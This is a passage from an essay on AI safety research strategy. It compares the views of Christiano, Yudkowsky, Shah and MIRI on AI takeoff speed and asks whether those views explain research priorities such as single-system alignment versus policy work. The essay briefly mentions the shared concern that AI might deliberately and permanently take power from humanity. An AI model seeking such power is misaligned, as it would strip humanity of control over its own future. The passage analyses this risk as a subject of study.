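In June 2022, Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's list of lethalities with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that AI had a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking power from humanity, that there might be no consensus about the risk until it was already serious, and that many projects described as alignment research did not address the main difficulties. He also agreed that AI might take only a few years to go from doing a tiny share of the world's intellectual work to doing most of it.

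Many of his disagreements were about research methods. He accepted that people would have to succeed on the first attempt that could kill everyone, but thought they could learn a lot from experiments and failures before it. He had forecast that AI would speed up AI research early on, and he expected it to speed up alignment research too. He also thought that people could often recognise good research that they could not have produced themselves. His view of takeoff supports the claim that AI would help with alignment research. It gives less support to the claim about recognising good research, which could be false even in the slowest takeoff.

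Shah's later work is the best evidence that views on takeoff affect research. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), he and his colleagues at Google DeepMind explicitly assume "approximate continuity", meaning that AI will not make large jumps in general ability without a matching increase in computing power or research effort. Their plan to test safety methods on each generation of AI and correct them before the next depends on this assumption. Progress could still be fast in calendar time, since AI might greatly increase the research effort. This fits Shah's earlier view that continuity mattered to him and speed did not.

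### How MIRI changed its priorities without changing its view of takeoff

For most of its history, MIRI concentrated on theoretical alignment research. In December 2020, nine months before the debates, it announced that the research programme it had started in 2017 had largely failed. By January 2024 it had reversed its priorities, putting policy first, public communication second and research third. It now sought an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to the public in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

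Yudkowsky's view of takeoff changed far less than MIRI's priorities did, so it can hardly explain the reversal. MIRI said it changed course because alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Public interest in AI also rose sharply after ChatGPT, which made politicians and readers easier to reach. By the ranking test, MIRI had sharply lowered its estimate of the value of alignment research and raised its estimate for public argument, and it could do both without changing its probability of fast takeoff.

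MIRI's reversal also fits poorly with Alexander's advice to work on theory if takeoff will be abrupt and on governments if it will be gradual. The organisation most closely associated with abrupt takeoff now works mainly on governments, while Christiano and Shah, who expect a more gradual one, have spent much of their time on technical alignment. Alexander could answer, probably correctly, that MIRI would prefer theory if it thought theory could succeed. But in that case, beliefs about how hard alignment is determine what to work on, even when views on takeoff favour something else.

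### Did belief in fast takeoff cause the focus on single systems?

Critics sometimes suspect that researchers study one AI at a time because they expect one AI to take over suddenly. This suspicion has some basis in the field's early years. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote in 2014 that the AI safety community had already "internalised" the idea of concentrating on fast takeoff, and that much of its attention went to AI that improves itself. Someone who expects a single winner to emerge within days has little reason to study how twenty AIs would bargain. But Cotton-Barratt and Ord recommended this focus as a hedge. A person could follow their advice while thinking fast takeoff unlikely, so we can't infer what researchers believed from their focus alone.

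As an explanation of the field since 2021, the suspicion does much worse:

| Person or group | View of takeoff | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI until about 2020 | Abrupt | Theory of single AI systems |
| MIRI since 2024 | Abrupt | Policy and public argument |
| Christiano | Probably gradual | Single-system alignment, then evaluations |
| Shah | Roughly continuous | Single-system alignment |
| Critch | Danger at any speed | Interactions among AIs and institutions |

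If belief in fast takeoff were the main cause, Christiano and Shah should have moved towards multi-agent research. The DeepMind paper is especially telling because it assumes continuity but sets aside the risks that arise from interactions among many people, organisations and AIs, and concentrates on misuse and misalignment.

The table covers only a few people, all of them prominent, so it cannot show what most researchers think. Their beliefs are also not independent. Someone who thinks intelligence has a simple core that AI developers might suddenly find will tend to expect both an abrupt takeoff and a hard alignment problem. A survey might therefore find that believers in fast takeoff prefer certain projects even if their views on takeoff did not affect their choice. Barnett's way of asking is better because it changes one belief and keeps the others fixed, but Shah is only one person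 predicting his own behaviour. It would be more informative to follow researchers who changed their minds about takeoff but not about alignment, and see whether they also changed projects.

The focus on single systems also has simpler explanations. A researcher can test one model on her own, whereas studying thousands of interacting agents takes more computing power and produces results that are harder to interpret. Companies employ many of the people in the field, and a company needs its own AI to do as its customers ask, whatever happens in the rest of the market. It has much less reason to pay for research on how its products and its competitors' might together harm people who are customers of neither.
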